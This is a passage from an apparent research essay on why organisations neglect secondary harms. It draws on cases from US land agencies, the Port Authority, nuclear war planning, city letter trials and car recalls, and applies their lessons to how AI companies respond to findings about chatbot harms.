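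The Service used timber quotas to judge its staff, and timber is much easier to measure than wildlife. In the mid-1980s one researcher estimated that tracking yearly changes in one major bird species in a single national forest could cost over $1 million a year. Congress's auditors found in 1991 that the Service and another land agency regularly failed to carry out even the wildlife monitoring in their own plans.

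Biber gives several reasons why an agency may not want better measurements of its work, even when it does badly because nobody can measure that work. Agencies pay less than private firms, so they attract staff who care about a mission, and staff who joined for one mission may not welcome evidence about another. Old habits and professional training also last a long time. In the 1950s, more than 90% of the Forest Service's professional employees were foresters, whose profession was organised around growing timber.

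These explanations overlap with identity and absorptive capacity, and the Forest Service fits all of them. Biber thinks its behaviour probably had more causes than are needed to explain it. The White House and the committees that set the Service's budget pressed for more timber, and part of that budget came from timber sales. The Service may have been doing what the White House and those committees wanted, though Biber argues that Congress as a whole never dropped the other duties and that the attitudes of the Service's staff also mattered. His case shows that neglect of a secondary duty can survive two changes in the law, but it can't show how much of the neglect came from measurement.

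A secondary duty can also fade after an agency has taken it up. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has a programme through which it argues for competition to other public bodies. According to Cooper, Pautler and Zywicki (2018), the programme peaked in the mid-1980s, declined, and recovered only under a later chairman, Timothy Muris. They suggest that its weak connection to the agency's core mission may partly explain the decline. The programme was also politically controversial, which could explain the decline on its own.

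### Pressure from another agency

If an agency neglects a duty because of its main job, Congress can give a second agency with a different main job the right to intervene. The legal scholars J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman studied such an arrangement in *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005), which involved the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses hydroelectric dams. Congress had told the commission to consider the environment, but for years it prioritised approving licences quickly. In 1986 Congress required it to take the comments of fish and wildlife agencies more seriously.

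Biber reports that DeShazo and Freeman found that the commission then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, and that this increase was associated with wildlife agencies participating more. This is better evidence than the Forest Service case because the law changed on a known date, so they could compare decisions before and after. But they did not analyse the effect of lawsuits, so some of the change may have come from fear of the courts. An agency that only comments also risks having its advice ignored, and it may stop criticising a sister agency if the harm to itself outweighs what the criticism achieves.

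The second agency can also have the power to block decisions. Since the early 1980s, the White House's Office of Management and Budget has reviewed proposed regulations to check whether their benefits justify their costs. In August 1983, its officials couldn't name any rule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued over their disapproval. Under President Clinton, almost half of all reviewed rules changed, as did almost 90% of the EPA's from 1998 to 2000. Agencies built up their own economic staff, partly to prepare for these reviews. Critics argued that under Reagan and the first President Bush the office was more interested in removing rules than in making them efficient, so the number of changes shows the office's power but not necessarily better decisions.

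This power depended on the President, who could punish agencies for defying the office but has limited time. The Endangered Species Act spreads the burden of enforcement. Other agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about actions that could threaten a species, and private citizens can sue agencies that don't. Biber thinks this can be more effective than comments alone, but that it leads to a lot of litigation.

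In an AI company, a safety team can play the role that other agencies play in Biber's cases. A team that can only comment on launches resembles the wildlife agencies, while one that can stop them is closer to the White House reviewers. If the analogy holds, the team that can stop launches should achieve more, but it should lose its influence if the chief executive stops backing it.

### Offices that change nothing

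Some organisations create an office to deal with a harm and then carry on as before. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that this happens because regulators, investors and the public expect a respectable organisation to have certain policies and departments. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and support, whether or not they help with its work. When an office's demands conflict with daily work, managers can keep the office but separate it from that work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers avoid looking closely at what the office achieves, and people assume that others are acting in good faith, so decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie.

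The chatbot company might respond to a critical newspaper article by setting up a wellbeing council. The council meets every three months and publishes principles, but its members never see a launch plan. They may be excellent psychologists and believe they are making a difference.

American environmental law may be a real example. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. By 2002, agencies were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. According to Biber, some agencies put their new environmental staff in units with little influence on planning. Others hired consultants to write the statements, and critics complained that agencies often began a statement only after committing to the project.

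The law led agencies to cancel some damaging projects, and several scholars praised the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, for changing how it made decisions. But one study found that the Corps rarely made significant changes to existing projects without pressure from outside the federal government. Biber concludes that the law worked much better where Congress, the courts or the public pressed the agency, and that the law's procedures mattered largely because people could enforce them in court. An internal team with no outside support should therefore achieve less than you would expect from its size.

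Researchers can easily call an office decoupled too early, because new staff need time to gain influence and an office that a company created for show may later become a real one. By the 1990s, the Forest Service had hired people from a wider range of professions, and its employees' attitudes to the environment had changed considerably. Biber thinks that the environmental laws probably contributed to this. A researcher studying the new staff in 1975 would have seen mostly paperwork. To tell decoupling from a slow start, a researcher can spend several years following the decisions that the office could affect and checking whether its staff get more access to them.

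### Uncomfortable knowledge

People can also keep a finding from becoming an issue. Rayner (2012), in *Uncomfortable knowledge*, argues that institutions need a simplified, consistent picture of the world to act. To keep it consistent, they have to leave out much of what people know, especially anything that contradicts it. He describes four ways they do this and calls them implicit, so they don't require anyone to conspire.

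**Denial** means refusing to acknowledge the information. Steven Yaffee's history of the spotted owl conflict, which Biber cites, describes Forest Service officials who had a "fundamental desire not to know more" about how logging affected the owl, because more knowledge could only conflict with their current plans.

**Dismissal** means considering the information just long enough to reject it as faulty or irrelevant. Yaffee cites a participant who said that officials refused to commit to changes in logging because they lacked "adequate data". The officials were partly responsible for the missing data.

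**Diversion** means drawing attention to another activity. The chatbot company could answer the memo about lost friends by paying for a campaign on healthy screen habits in schools. The campaign might do some good, but it would be aimed at schoolchildren, and the messages were written by adults using the company's own product.

**Displacement** means managing a stand-in for the problem instead of the problem itself. Some of the Forest Service's planning models in the 1970s and 1980s required a minimum amount of timber regardless of the effect on other resources, and could take only limited account of scenery, wilderness and wildlife. A planner could find the best solution in the model while the forest got worse in ways the model left out. An AI company would be doing something similar if it trained a chatbot to give good answers to a fixed set of test questions about loneliness but never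 checked how its users were doing.

The list's weakness is that critics can apply it to almost any response except doing what they want. A company that rightly rejects a badly designed study is still dismissing it. A fairer test compares how the company treats welcome and unwelcome findings of similar quality. If executives accept a survey of 200 users as proof that people love a new feature, but demand a randomised trial before they will discuss loneliness, their standards of evidence can't explain the difference.

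An organisation that lacks the means to find something out is also hard to tell from one that would rather not know. Alvesson (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, emphasises that members of organisations actively try not to learn about matters relevant to their professional roles. Both explanations are plausible for the spotted owl, since wildlife surveys were expensive and their results were unwelcome. Offering the information for free would help distinguish them. If an outside laboratory offered to measure emotional dependence at no cost and without publishing the results, a company short of money or skills should accept. A company that refuses may have other reasons, such as its users' privacy, but cost would not explain its refusal.

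### The case for a narrow mission

In 1999 the economists Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole gave a reason why neglect of secondary duties may be worth accepting. Many officials can't earn bonuses, and work partly to build a reputation with future employers. Outsiders can tell whether an official did well if her agency has one clear goal. If it has six vague ones, a poor result on one could mean that she is weak or that she was busy with the others. Effort then improves her reputation less, so she has less reason to make it. As Biber summarises the argument, an agency can motivate its staff better by narrowing a broad goal to something that others can judge.

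If the argument applies to AI developers, a safety team that monitors ten harms may monitor all of them badly, and some should be assigned to a different body. A public health institute, for example, already employs people who can study loneliness, and it gains nothing when users spend longer talking to a chatbot. Congress followed similar reasoning in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both developed nuclear power and regulated its safety. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

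Three well-known failures seem to support such separations. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail* examines the American agency responsible for offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Federal Reserve before and during the financial crisis, and Japan's nuclear safety agency, which also had to promote nuclear power. All three had duties that could conflict, but so do most agencies, and a list of failures doesn't show how many others combine such duties successfully.

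Dividing goals among separate agencies also has limits. Biber argues that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining and recreation on the same land. Someone would have to coordinate them, and the coordinator would face the original problem of conflicting goals. Lee (2019) objects that organising agencies around a core mission encourages selective attention. An agency allowed to ignore a harm may also stop passing on what it learns about it.

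A chatbot is like the land in this respect. An outside institute could measure emotional dependence and propose a limit, but only the developer can change how the model talks. It probably makes sense for the outside body to measure the harm and set a minimum standard, and for the developer to decide how to meet it. That requires an outside body with the staff, data and legal power to do its part. Without one, nobody will be responsible for the harm if the developer hands it off.

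### Where the theories disagree

Theories about incentives assume that people understand the finding, while theories about learning assume that they may not. Their predictions should therefore differ most on the effect of stronger evidence. A clearer study or a team of specialists can supply missing knowledge, but if the people in charge have too much to lose by acting, neither will help much until someone changes their incentives. Public pressure is a poorer test because almost every theory allows for some effect, and they differ mainly on whether it changes daily work.

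The table extends each theory to safety findings and supposes that only one thing changes at a time.

| Explanation | Stronger evidence | Public pressure | Regulation | In-house team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Helps if it reaches a regular decision meeting | Helps while the issue stays on the agenda | Helps if it creates a standing report or meeting | Helps if it attends launch meetings |
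| Identity | Little effect if the harm seems to be someone else's job | Helps if critics show a conflict with what the company claims to be | Produces compliance but little beyond it | Stays marginal unless colleagues see its subject as part of the mission |
| Learning | Helps most where specialists can already read it | Little effect unless the company hires experts | Helps if it requires research or expertise | Large effect, including on the use of outside findings |
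| Incentives and divided goals | Little effect while other work pays much better | Helps if it costs the company sales, staff or political support | Helps if penalties or blocked launches outweigh the gain | Little effect without power over launches |
| Decoupling | Little effect on daily work | Produces new policies and offices, with the same decisions | Produces paperwork unless someone inspects the work | Exists, but seldom changes a decision |
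| Uncomfortable knowledge | May meet stronger resistance | Shifts the response from denial to diversion | Encourages managing the required score and not the harm | Colleagues dismiss its unwelcome findings |

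## Historical case studies: homelessness, nuclear fire and environmental lending

The predictions in the table assume that one thing changes at a time, but in real organisations several things usually change at once. Researchers have to work out afterwards which changes mattered. Some do this by following a single organisation for years, using interviews, documents and sometimes their own observation.

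### Homeless people in the bus terminal

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey runs airports, bridges, tunnels, harbour facilities and a large bus terminal in Manhattan. In the 1980s it also ran the World Trade Center. Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich interviewed its managers and employees about the homeless people who sheltered in its buildings. Their 1991 article on the results became one of the most cited on organisational identity.

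According to Hollingsworth's textbook summary, *Real World Case Study*, staff most often described the Port Authority as a body of technical experts and not a social services agency. They also called it ethical, a superior provider of transport, a symbol of the region, a "fixer" with a can-do attitude, and a family that deserved their loyalty.

In 1982 the number of homeless people in the bus terminal increased. Property prices in Manhattan were rising and many cheap single-room hotels closed, which put hundreds of men on the street. The Port Authority had just renovated and enlarged the terminal, so the newcomers stood out. It treated them as a police matter, and its own officers used New York's anti-loitering law to evict them.

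By 1985 homeless people were also sheltering in the airports and the World Trade Center, and managers had to set aside money for the problem. The managers still wanted homeless people out of the buildings, but those at the bus terminal now looked for social services agencies that would take them in.

In 1987, New York City repealed the anti-loitering law, crack cocaine increased the number of homeless people, and the police union, which was in a contract dispute, spread damaging stories about the Port Authority in the press. People began to complain that the evictions were inhumane. The Port Authority set up a central Homeless Project Team and paid for research. In 1988 its leaders argued publicly that homelessness was a regional problem, and they funded two drop-in centres. When the city authorities balked at running the centres, Port Authority staff became resigned to doing the job themselves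 and began to see it as somewhat heroic. By 1989, when the study ended, they saw their organisation as a "quiet advocate" for the homeless.

Identity can explain both the slow start and the later effort. Transport experts had no obvious reason to shelter anyone, so they sent for the police. But they also thought of themselves as ethical and as a symbol of the region, and the newspaper stories contradicted both beliefs. Their image, meaning what they thought outsiders believed about them, now gave them a reason to act. The project team, research study and new buildings that followed also fit their identity.

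The order of events supports part of this account. Staff had known about the homeless people for five years before the Port Authority created the team, so ignorance can't explain the delay. The events of 1987 are weaker evidence, because the bad press came in the same year as the repeal, which took away the usual way of removing people. The Port Authority would have needed a new approach even without the bad press. The drop-in centres are better evidence for identity and image, since the repeal didn't require anyone to fund them. But a centre near the bus terminal also had a practical use, because it gave homeless people somewhere else to go.

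The list of traits is also long enough to fit almost any outcome. If the Port Authority had kept evicting people throughout the 1980s, the trait "not a social services agency" would have explained that too. Descriptions of the organisation's identity recorded before 1982 would allow a stricter test.

The Port Authority did not make anyone homeless, and critics could blame it only for how it treated people who were already on the street. Its leaders could therefore take up homelessness without admitting that their buses had done any harm. A chatbot company that took up emotional dependence, however, would have to consider whether its own product was the cause.

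The Port Authority's efforts did not end homelessness in its buildings. In April 2016, Dawid's *Chronic Homelessness Persists at New York City Transit Hubs and Airports* cited a *New York Times* report that people seeking shelter were still a familiar sight in the main bus terminal, where there were more of them than at the airports. This is weak evidence about the quality of the two centres, because fixing the city's housing was never the Port Authority's job. But an organisation can take up a problem without reducing it much, and a study that ended in 1989 can't show whether the Port Authority kept up the effort.

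### Fire in the war plans

In July 1943 an air raid on Hamburg started fires that burned more than five square miles of the city within six hours. Fire also destroyed much of Tokyo and Dresden, and spread through Hiroshima and Nagasaki after the atomic bombs. Yet for more than half a century, American officials predicting the damage from nuclear weapons calculated the effects of blast and left out fire. Lynn Eden's book *Whole World on Fire* (2004) tries to explain why, using government reports and interviews.

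Her main concept is the organisational frame. As Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden’s Whole World on Fire*, quotes her definition, a frame covers four things:

- what counts as a problem;
- how people represent the problem;
- which strategies they use to solve it;
- what constraints and requirements a solution has to meet.

The war planners had a "blast frame". Their announced policy was to bomb military and industrial targets precisely, so they needed to know whether a given weapon would destroy a given target. Soon after the Second World War, analysts concluded that fire was unpredictable because it depended on too many variables, such as the weather. Blast seemed to allow the objective, quantitative answer that people with their training wanted.

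Eden's account also explains how this early judgement lasted. In *Response to My Critics* (2006), she argues that an organisation's history and goals determine what kinds of specialists it recruits. The specialists then build what she calls knowledge-laden routines, procedures that contain the results of earlier research. In the war plans, blast specialists produced data for the procedure that calculated damage, and people who used the procedure needed more blast data and more blast specialists. The procedure did not include fire, so a planner who looked for good data on fire would have found little, and could reasonably have concluded that the early analysts had been right.

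This resembles absorptive capacity, because people who know a subject find it easier to learn more about it. Eden adds that a procedure stays in use after the people who designed it have left. A new planner in 1975 could leave fire out without having any opinion about it, just by doing the calculation as his predecessors had.

Psychologists use the term "frame" for the way someone presents an outcome, since people choose differently when they hear about the chance of survival rather than the chance of death. An organisational frame also affects which outcomes anyone calculates. Eden describes a briefing on the nuclear war plan at which an officer went quickly through many slides showing the percentage of each type of target the weapons would destroy. When someone in the audience asked how many people the plan would kill, the officer replied that they were talking about "counter-military operations",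 and continued.

On the size of the error, Eden accepts the view of two physicists, Theodore Postol and Harold Brode, about larger weapons exploded in or near cities. In most weather, including most rain, fog and snow, fire would probably do damage farther out than blast, and sometimes much farther. The damaged area matters more than the distance, and it grows with the square of the distance. In a hypothetical case where fire reached one and a half times as far as blast, it would cover 2.25 times the area, and at twice the distance it would cover four times the area.

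Postol and Brode also argued that fire was about as predictable as blast. They did not persuade the Pentagon, which decided in 1992 not to rethink fire damage in the war plan. When Eden wrote her reply in 2006, the advocates of including fire had still not succeeded.

### Whether the planners could have predicted fire

The best-informed objection came from Peter Zimmerman, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons since 1980. In his review for *Physics Today*, also titled *Whole World on Fire* (2005), Zimmerman pointed out that experts had long known about fire. In 1950, the physicist Hans Bethe published maps in *Scientific American* comparing the effects of a small and a very large bomb. But planners had no reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. Zimmerman thought Eden had mistaken ordinary government work for a conspiracy. In his view, poorly paid people were doing a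 secret and unpleasant job under pressure, and agencies are slow to change.

The charge of conspiracy doesn't fit Eden's explanation very well. Her 2006 reply to three other commentators deals with a similar suggestion from Hughes, that officials avoided the subject because they or the public would have found fire too horrible. Eden had looked for this and found no particular military sensitivity about fire and no fear that the details of the calculations would reach the public. A routine that everyone follows in good faith is close to what Zimmerman calls inertia. However, Eden did give critics some reason to suspect a motive. Hughes quotes her as writing that planners "did not want to think of nuclear weapons as incendiary weapons", which sounds more like avoidance than habit.

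Zimmerman's point about prediction is harder to answer, and the answer depends on the decade. He and Eden agree that nobody had a good method for predicting fire damage before the 1980s, but they disagree about why. Zimmerman thinks planners left out fire because they couldn't calculate it. Eden thinks they couldn't calculate it partly because their organisations had stopped trying. To choose between these explanations, one would want to know how much money and staff went into fire research compared with blast research, and whether the fire researchers were making progress when support ran out. Eden doesn't address this in her reply, but explains why she trusts Postol and Brode. They reasoned from simple physics, their results agreed with historical fires, and Postol could explain why other models, which worked at too small a scale, had failed.

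Zimmerman's explanation is weaker for the period after the 1980s, because methods existed by then and the Pentagon still decided against using them. But a separate group of government officials and engineers who studied fire disagreed with the physicists and maintained that nobody could predict firestorms, so the 1992 decision doesn't show that officials rejected settled science. Eden admits that she treated the question as closed while the argument was still going on, and that her physicists might turn out to be wrong. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson thought she should have stayed neutral.

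How much we can learn from this case about safety findings depends on whether Postol and Brode were right. If they were, the war plans show an organisation failing for years to take up good evidence, but if not, the planners were being careful. Organisational research can't settle whether they were right.

Zimmerman also objected to the book's opening scenario, a nuclear explosion at the Pentagon. He says that Eden placed the explosion at ground level, where blast does less damage. A planner would normally explode the bomb in the air, because shock waves reflected from the ground then strengthen the blast. He adds that blast destroyed a far larger area of Hiroshima than fire did. Eden's reply doesn't discuss the height of the explosion. The two reviewers also disagree on the size of the bomb in her scenario, which is 100 kilotons according to Zimmerman and 300 according to Hughes.

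However, Zimmerman also writes that blast dominates up to perhaps 100 kilotons, and that larger weapons are useful mainly for the fires they start. Hiroshima is therefore a poor guide to the larger weapons. If experts knew that these weapons worked mainly by fire, the planners' decision to calculate their effects from blast alone is more puzzling.

The purpose of the calculation partly explains why planners left out fire. A planner who has to be sure of destroying a factory can cautiously count only blast damage, because any fire damage would add to it. But leaving out fire is reckless when estimating how many people would die, because it counts fire's victims as zero, and even a poor estimate would be better than that. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they used a test of how often a chatbot gives harmful answers as evidence of how its users were doing after a year.

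Eden mostly studied organisations from the inside, below the level of presidents and senior commanders. She judged that presidential directives left the military much freedom over the details, but accepted that research starting from the top might lead to a different conclusion. She had also wanted to compare the American planners with British and Russian ones, but learned little from the few retired Russian generals she asked. If British and Russian planners, with different histories and specialists, also left out fire, the difficulty of the physics would look like the better explanation.

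### The World Bank and the governments that own it

The war planners had a lot of freedom over the details of their work. The World Bank, which lends for development, by contrast belongs to its member governments, which can press it to change. By the 1980s environmental campaigners were attacking the Bank for financing dams and roads that destroyed forests and displaced people. The Bank created an environment department in 1987.

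The political scientists Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney argued in 2003 that pressure from member governments explained the Bank's environmental reforms. Tamar Gutner criticised their account in 2005, and they published a reply. The dispute raises the question of what counts as change, which anyone studying such reforms has to answer.

A development bank can respond to environmental criticism by lending more for projects such as sewage treatment and forest protection, or by changing how it plans roads and dams. Member governments can easily count the green projects, but judging whether a change in planning made a road through a forest less destructive takes years of fieldwork. If a bank that makes 100 loans a year raises the number of green ones from 2 to 10, its green lending grows fivefold, but the other 90 loans may be as harmful as before. That would be close to decoupling, even if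 the green projects are worthwhile.

Crediting the governments also requires separating their influence from that of the campaigners, who were pressing the governments and the Bank at the same time. It would help to know whether the Bank changed when governments with large voting shares changed their position, or whenever a project caused a scandal.

### "Not my business"

Within an organisation, some employees take up an environmental problem and others ignore it. Pratima Bansal argued in 2003 that individual concern and organisational values both affect how a firm responds. *Not My Business* (Hoppmann, Richert and Busch, 2023) examines why colleagues react differently to the same information.

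The researchers spent 18 months, from June 2015 to December 2016, with a German car dealer that they call CarCorp. It had 290 employees and eight branches, and had done very little about sustainability. They interviewed 19 people, some of them three times, in 33 formal interviews, and spent more than 49 hours observing meetings, workshops and the premises. They also intervened by metering the company's energy use, working out what it could save, and presenting the results to its managers.

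The savings came to about $74,000 and 280 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and would have cut the electricity bill by 37%. The presentation put these figures in terms car dealers could picture, such as 3,000 washing machine cycles. The chief executive said he had never expected savings on that scale, and wanted to move faster. Alex, who managed a sales department, later said he couldn't remember the content. "It was about energy and what it means for the company", he recalled, adding that many topics did not relate to him.

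Hoppmann and colleagues attribute the difference to role identity, a person's view of their own job. Someone with an "economic" role identity thinks the job is to sell or repair cars, while someone with a "hybrid" one thinks it also includes looking after the environment. Role identity is separate from the belief that environmental measures pay for themselves. Zack, another manager, held that belief from the start, but gave the initiative only limited support until he also came to see it as part of his job.

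The study describes three ways in which people with an economic role identity kept the information out:

- **Disregarding:** Alex sat through the presentation and retained almost none of it.
- **Deleting:** Tracey, a service clerk, deleted every email from the sustainability team without reading it.
- **Dodging:** some employees stayed out of roles in which they would have received the information.

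By the end, the study rated ten of the 19 as strong supporters. All ten had a hybrid role identity and believed the measures would pay. The eight who gave no support all had an economic role identity, and none believed the measures would pay. One man had a hybrid role identity but expected the measures to cost money, and gave limited support.

The pattern may look neater than it was, because the same researchers rated role identity, belief and support, largely from the same conversations, and a person who sounded keen could easily score well on all three. They rated all 19 people in every phase but formally interviewed only seven of them before the last phase. Joe and Thom, two of the three people whose minds the presentation changed, had also volunteered to help analyse the energy data and had spent far more time on it than Alex had.

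The evidence for dodging is the weakest. The employees who supposedly dodged the information had not joined the sustainability team, perhaps only because they were busy, and nobody had told them about the savings. Tracey's case is also weaker than it looks. She deleted news about the environment, but the team's messages to staff left out the details of the cost savings, so nobody knows how she would have responded to news of saving $74,000.

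Workload explains some of the rest. Damien, whom the study counts among those who gave no support, said that he liked the sustainability team and could get involved if the company freed up some of his time. The company did this for others. It moved the team's meetings from after work, at about five o'clock, to between three and five, and Joe got a new contract that let him spend 30% of his time on sustainability. These changes made a new identity possible but also gave people time to do the work, and either could have produced the extra effort.

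Colleagues made it harder for people to change their roles. Some mocked the team's members as muesli-eating cyclists, and others left washrags in its suggestion box. Two members left because they could not combine the work with their other duties. A safety researcher who moves into a product group could face similar difficulties if colleagues have to cover for her while she studies a harm they don't consider the group's concern.

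CarCorp was an easy test in one respect. The chief executive limited the project to internal matters, such as lighting and paper, and excluded what the company sold. Most of the measures saved money. If some managers ignored a finding that would have saved their company money, they should be more likely to ignore one that costs money. But a finding about serious injury might hold people's attention better than one about lighting. Hoppmann and colleagues call for studies of firms where environmental protection conflicts with profit.

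### Critics with no power to stop a launch

None of these organisations builds AI, but Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI companies share the habits that came before well-known disasters in other industries. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs.) They argue that companies treat good scores on bias or toxicity tests as proof of safety, when the harm depends on how people use the system and what else it connects to.

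Kroll and colleagues claim that company goals reward releases and growth, and that safety reviewers can't veto a launch. They also claim that managers sideline research on harms, send its findings through the legal and public relations departments, and treat the risk as reputational. As an example, they cite Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, who testified in 2021 that the company had ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram and the mental health of teenage girls.

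They are also sceptical of the obvious remedy of appointing an internal critic. In experiments on teams, a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew they were only playing a part. A real critic may do no better without independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions. Kroll and colleagues add a condition that companies could adopt fairly easily. The organisation should agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, so that the critic doesn't have to win the argument again each time.

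The paper argues by analogy and supports its claims about AI companies mostly with public examples. Haugen's testimony is one former employee's account of one company. The general claim that safety review has no veto is too broad. Under its framework, OpenAI can hold back a model over weapons or hacking, and in 2026 it held one back. The claim fits peripheral harms better, since no test of emotional dependence or bias has a published score that would stop a launch.

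Choosing cases because they ended in disaster also makes it hard to judge how dangerous an organisation's habits are. Rushed schedules and a dislike of bad news are common, and most organisations with these habits never have a famous accident. To find out how dangerous the habits are, one would also have to study organisations that had them but had no disaster.

### One organisation at a time

The other cases have the same difficulty, but they are still useful. A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. The Port Authority took up a problem that its members regarded as someone else's job, which disproves the claim that organisations never do so. A case can also show how one event led to another, if the researcher has the dates and asks what else changed. Eden traced how a judgement from the 1940s survived in a procedure, which a survey of military officers would probably have missed.

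A case study can't show how common a response is. The Port Authority study doesn't show how many other transport agencies had homeless people in their stations in the 1980s, how many of those got bad press, or how many just hired more guards. Researchers tend to write about organisations that changed in an interesting way or failed spectacularly, rather than agencies that received a few complaints and did nothing for ten years.

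Suppose there were 100 such agencies. Newspapers attacked 60 of them, and six of those opened a shelter. Of the 40 that newspapers left alone, four opened one. The rate is 10% in both groups, so the press made no difference. But a researcher who studied only the ten agencies with shelters would find that six had received bad press, and at each of the six she could probably find a manager who remembered the headlines. To see that the headlines made no difference, she would also have to study the 90 agencies that did not open a shelter.

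## Statistical studies of which findings organisations adopt

Complete lists of safety findings, including those that led to no action, are rare because few organisations record the evidence they ignored. The closest substitutes cover city letters, car recalls, aircraft and pollution.

### Better evidence and existing letters

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) draws on a full list of trials that American cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve public services. The trials tested small changes to the letters, emails and texts that cities send to residents. In one trial, some drivers with overdue traffic fines got the usual letter and others got a simpler one, and the city compared how many in each group paid within three months. The letters were assigned at random, so a clear difference between the groups had to come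 from the wording.

The team shared its records of trials from 2015 to 2019. Over a year starting in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues asked each city department what it had sent since its trial. They got answers for all 73 trials, from 30 cities, and the cities had adopted the tested wording after 20 of them (27%).

This is the cleanest available test of whether better evidence makes adoption more likely, because most other reasons for ignoring a finding were absent. The cities had helped design the trials, and the evidence came from their own residents. Lawyers and communications staff had dealt with most objections before a trial began, and the changes were cheap. Staff also understood the results. Years later, 14 of the 15 trial results they mentioned matched the records. Some of the new wordings worked far better than others, so if strong evidence affected adoption, the effect should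 have been visible.

| What differed between trials | Adoption rate | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the improvement | Bottom third: 17% | Top third: 38% |
| Statistical significance of a positive result | Not significant: 25% | Significant: 30% |
| Size of the city | Smaller: 22% | Larger: 32% |
| City staff who had worked on the trial | All had left: 19% | At least one remained: 33% |
| The letter or message itself | New for the trial: 12% | Already in use: 67% |

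Only the last difference is too large to attribute to chance. Before publishing, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of similar teams, to predict the results. On average they expected a gap of 11 percentage points between new and existing letters, but the actual gap was 55.

Cities also adopted 25% of the wordings that had no effect or made things worse. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, points out that a negative result was almost as likely to lead to adoption as a positive one. That is true of all 73 trials together, but the pattern differed depending on whether the letter was already in use. Where it was, cities adopted nine of the ten wordings with significant results and five of the other eleven. Where the letter was new, the published percentages imply that they adopted one of the 23 wordings with significant results and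 five of the other 29.

Stronger evidence seems to raise uptake, but only where the organisation already has a routine that can use it. The numbers are small, and if evidence made no difference to existing letters, a gap at least as large as nine in ten against five in eleven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

DellaVigna and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting adoption into two decisions. A city first decides whether to send anything, then what to write. If the city already sends a letter, it has someone to send it and a date for sending it, so only the wording is left to decide, and evidence can settle that. For a new letter, someone has to create the routine. Whenever a city failed to adopt a new letter, it sent nothing at all after the trial.

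The cost of paper and postage can't account for the gap, because it was just as wide for emails and texts. Differences in how well cities are run can't account for it either, since it remained in comparisons of trials within the same city. But only ten cities had trials of both kinds, and nobody randomly assigned letters to be new or old. Existing letters may differ from new ones in ways the records don't show, such as by dealing with matters a department has always cared about.

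The paper also estimates how far the trials moved officials' beliefs. In its model, an official starts with a belief about how many percentage points a new wording will add, and averages it with the trial's result:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × trial result

w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₛ²)

Here σ₀ is how unsure the official was beforehand, and σₛ is how imprecise the trial was. The estimates are 0.4 points for the old belief and 0.23 for σ₀. In the median trial σₛ² was 0.35, which makes w about 0.13. A trial that found a gain of 5 points would therefore raise the official's belief only from 0.4 to 1.0. These figures are shaky, because a version of the model in which officials ignore the trial fits the data better. A low w also doesn't necessarily mean that officials were stubborn, because someone who believed the result but had nobody to send the letter would look the same in the data.

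City officials gave a similar account. DellaVigna and colleagues asked staff what would most have helped the adoption of 25 successful trials that had not been adopted, and asked 45 officials elsewhere what would help most. Both groups ranked priority from decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and reminders last. One official said that evaluation was an addition to people's regular jobs and "falls off their priority list" if their manager didn't expect it. This is close to what the theory of incentives predicts for work that nobody rewards. The theory of learning fits less well, since the staff understood the findings but did not act on them.

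The main figures may understate the influence of evidence. In 22% of cases, staff said that a trial had led them to use similar wording elsewhere or to run more trials. This was more common after significant results, but it made no difference whether the original letter was new. DellaVigna and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because it relies on what staff chose to mention.

Collecting fines and unpaid bills is ordinary city business, so these findings were very close to the cities' core mission, and none involved blaming anyone for harm. The adoption rate for findings about peripheral harms is probably lower than 27%, though the study doesn't show how much lower. The importance of an existing routine is more likely than the 27% rate to apply to those findings. Michael Kremer and colleagues found something similar in development aid, where innovations that used existing distribution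 networks were three times as likely to spread widely, although they may also have been cheaper.

A chatbot company that learns its model is too flattering can change the training examples it already uses. It might need a regular survey of people who close their accounts, and someone to run it, before it can act on the messages about lost friends. If the company behaves like the cities, another study of loneliness will change little about what it does until that survey exists.

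Software companies run far more trials than cities do, usually by showing two versions of a product to different users. DellaVigna and colleagues know of no complete record of what companies do with the results. They suspect that inertia matters there too, except on platforms that automatically switch everyone to the winning version. Automatic switching removes the delay, but it also adopts whichever version scores higher on the chosen measure. If that measure is time spent in the product, the platform will pick the version that keeps lonely people talking longer.

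### Recalls that carmakers choose

The cities had volunteered for their trials, but regulators often deal with companies that would rather not act. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) tested whether a company learns from a problem it is forced to fix, as many people assume. They studied recalls of passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999, some of which carmakers had started voluntarily and others of which they had been forced to make.

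Theories of learning differ on whether organisations should learn more from investigations they choose to make or from those ordered by outsiders. People who choose to investigate a problem may look harder for its cause, while people under orders may do the minimum and defend themselves. But an outside order may also shock a complacent company into learning.

Haunschild and Rhee studied car recalls using a learning curve, a method engineers developed for factories, where the cost of making each unit tends to fall as total output grows. They replaced output with a carmaker's past recalls, both voluntary and forced, and tested whether more experience of each kind led to fewer recalls later. Carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from forced ones.

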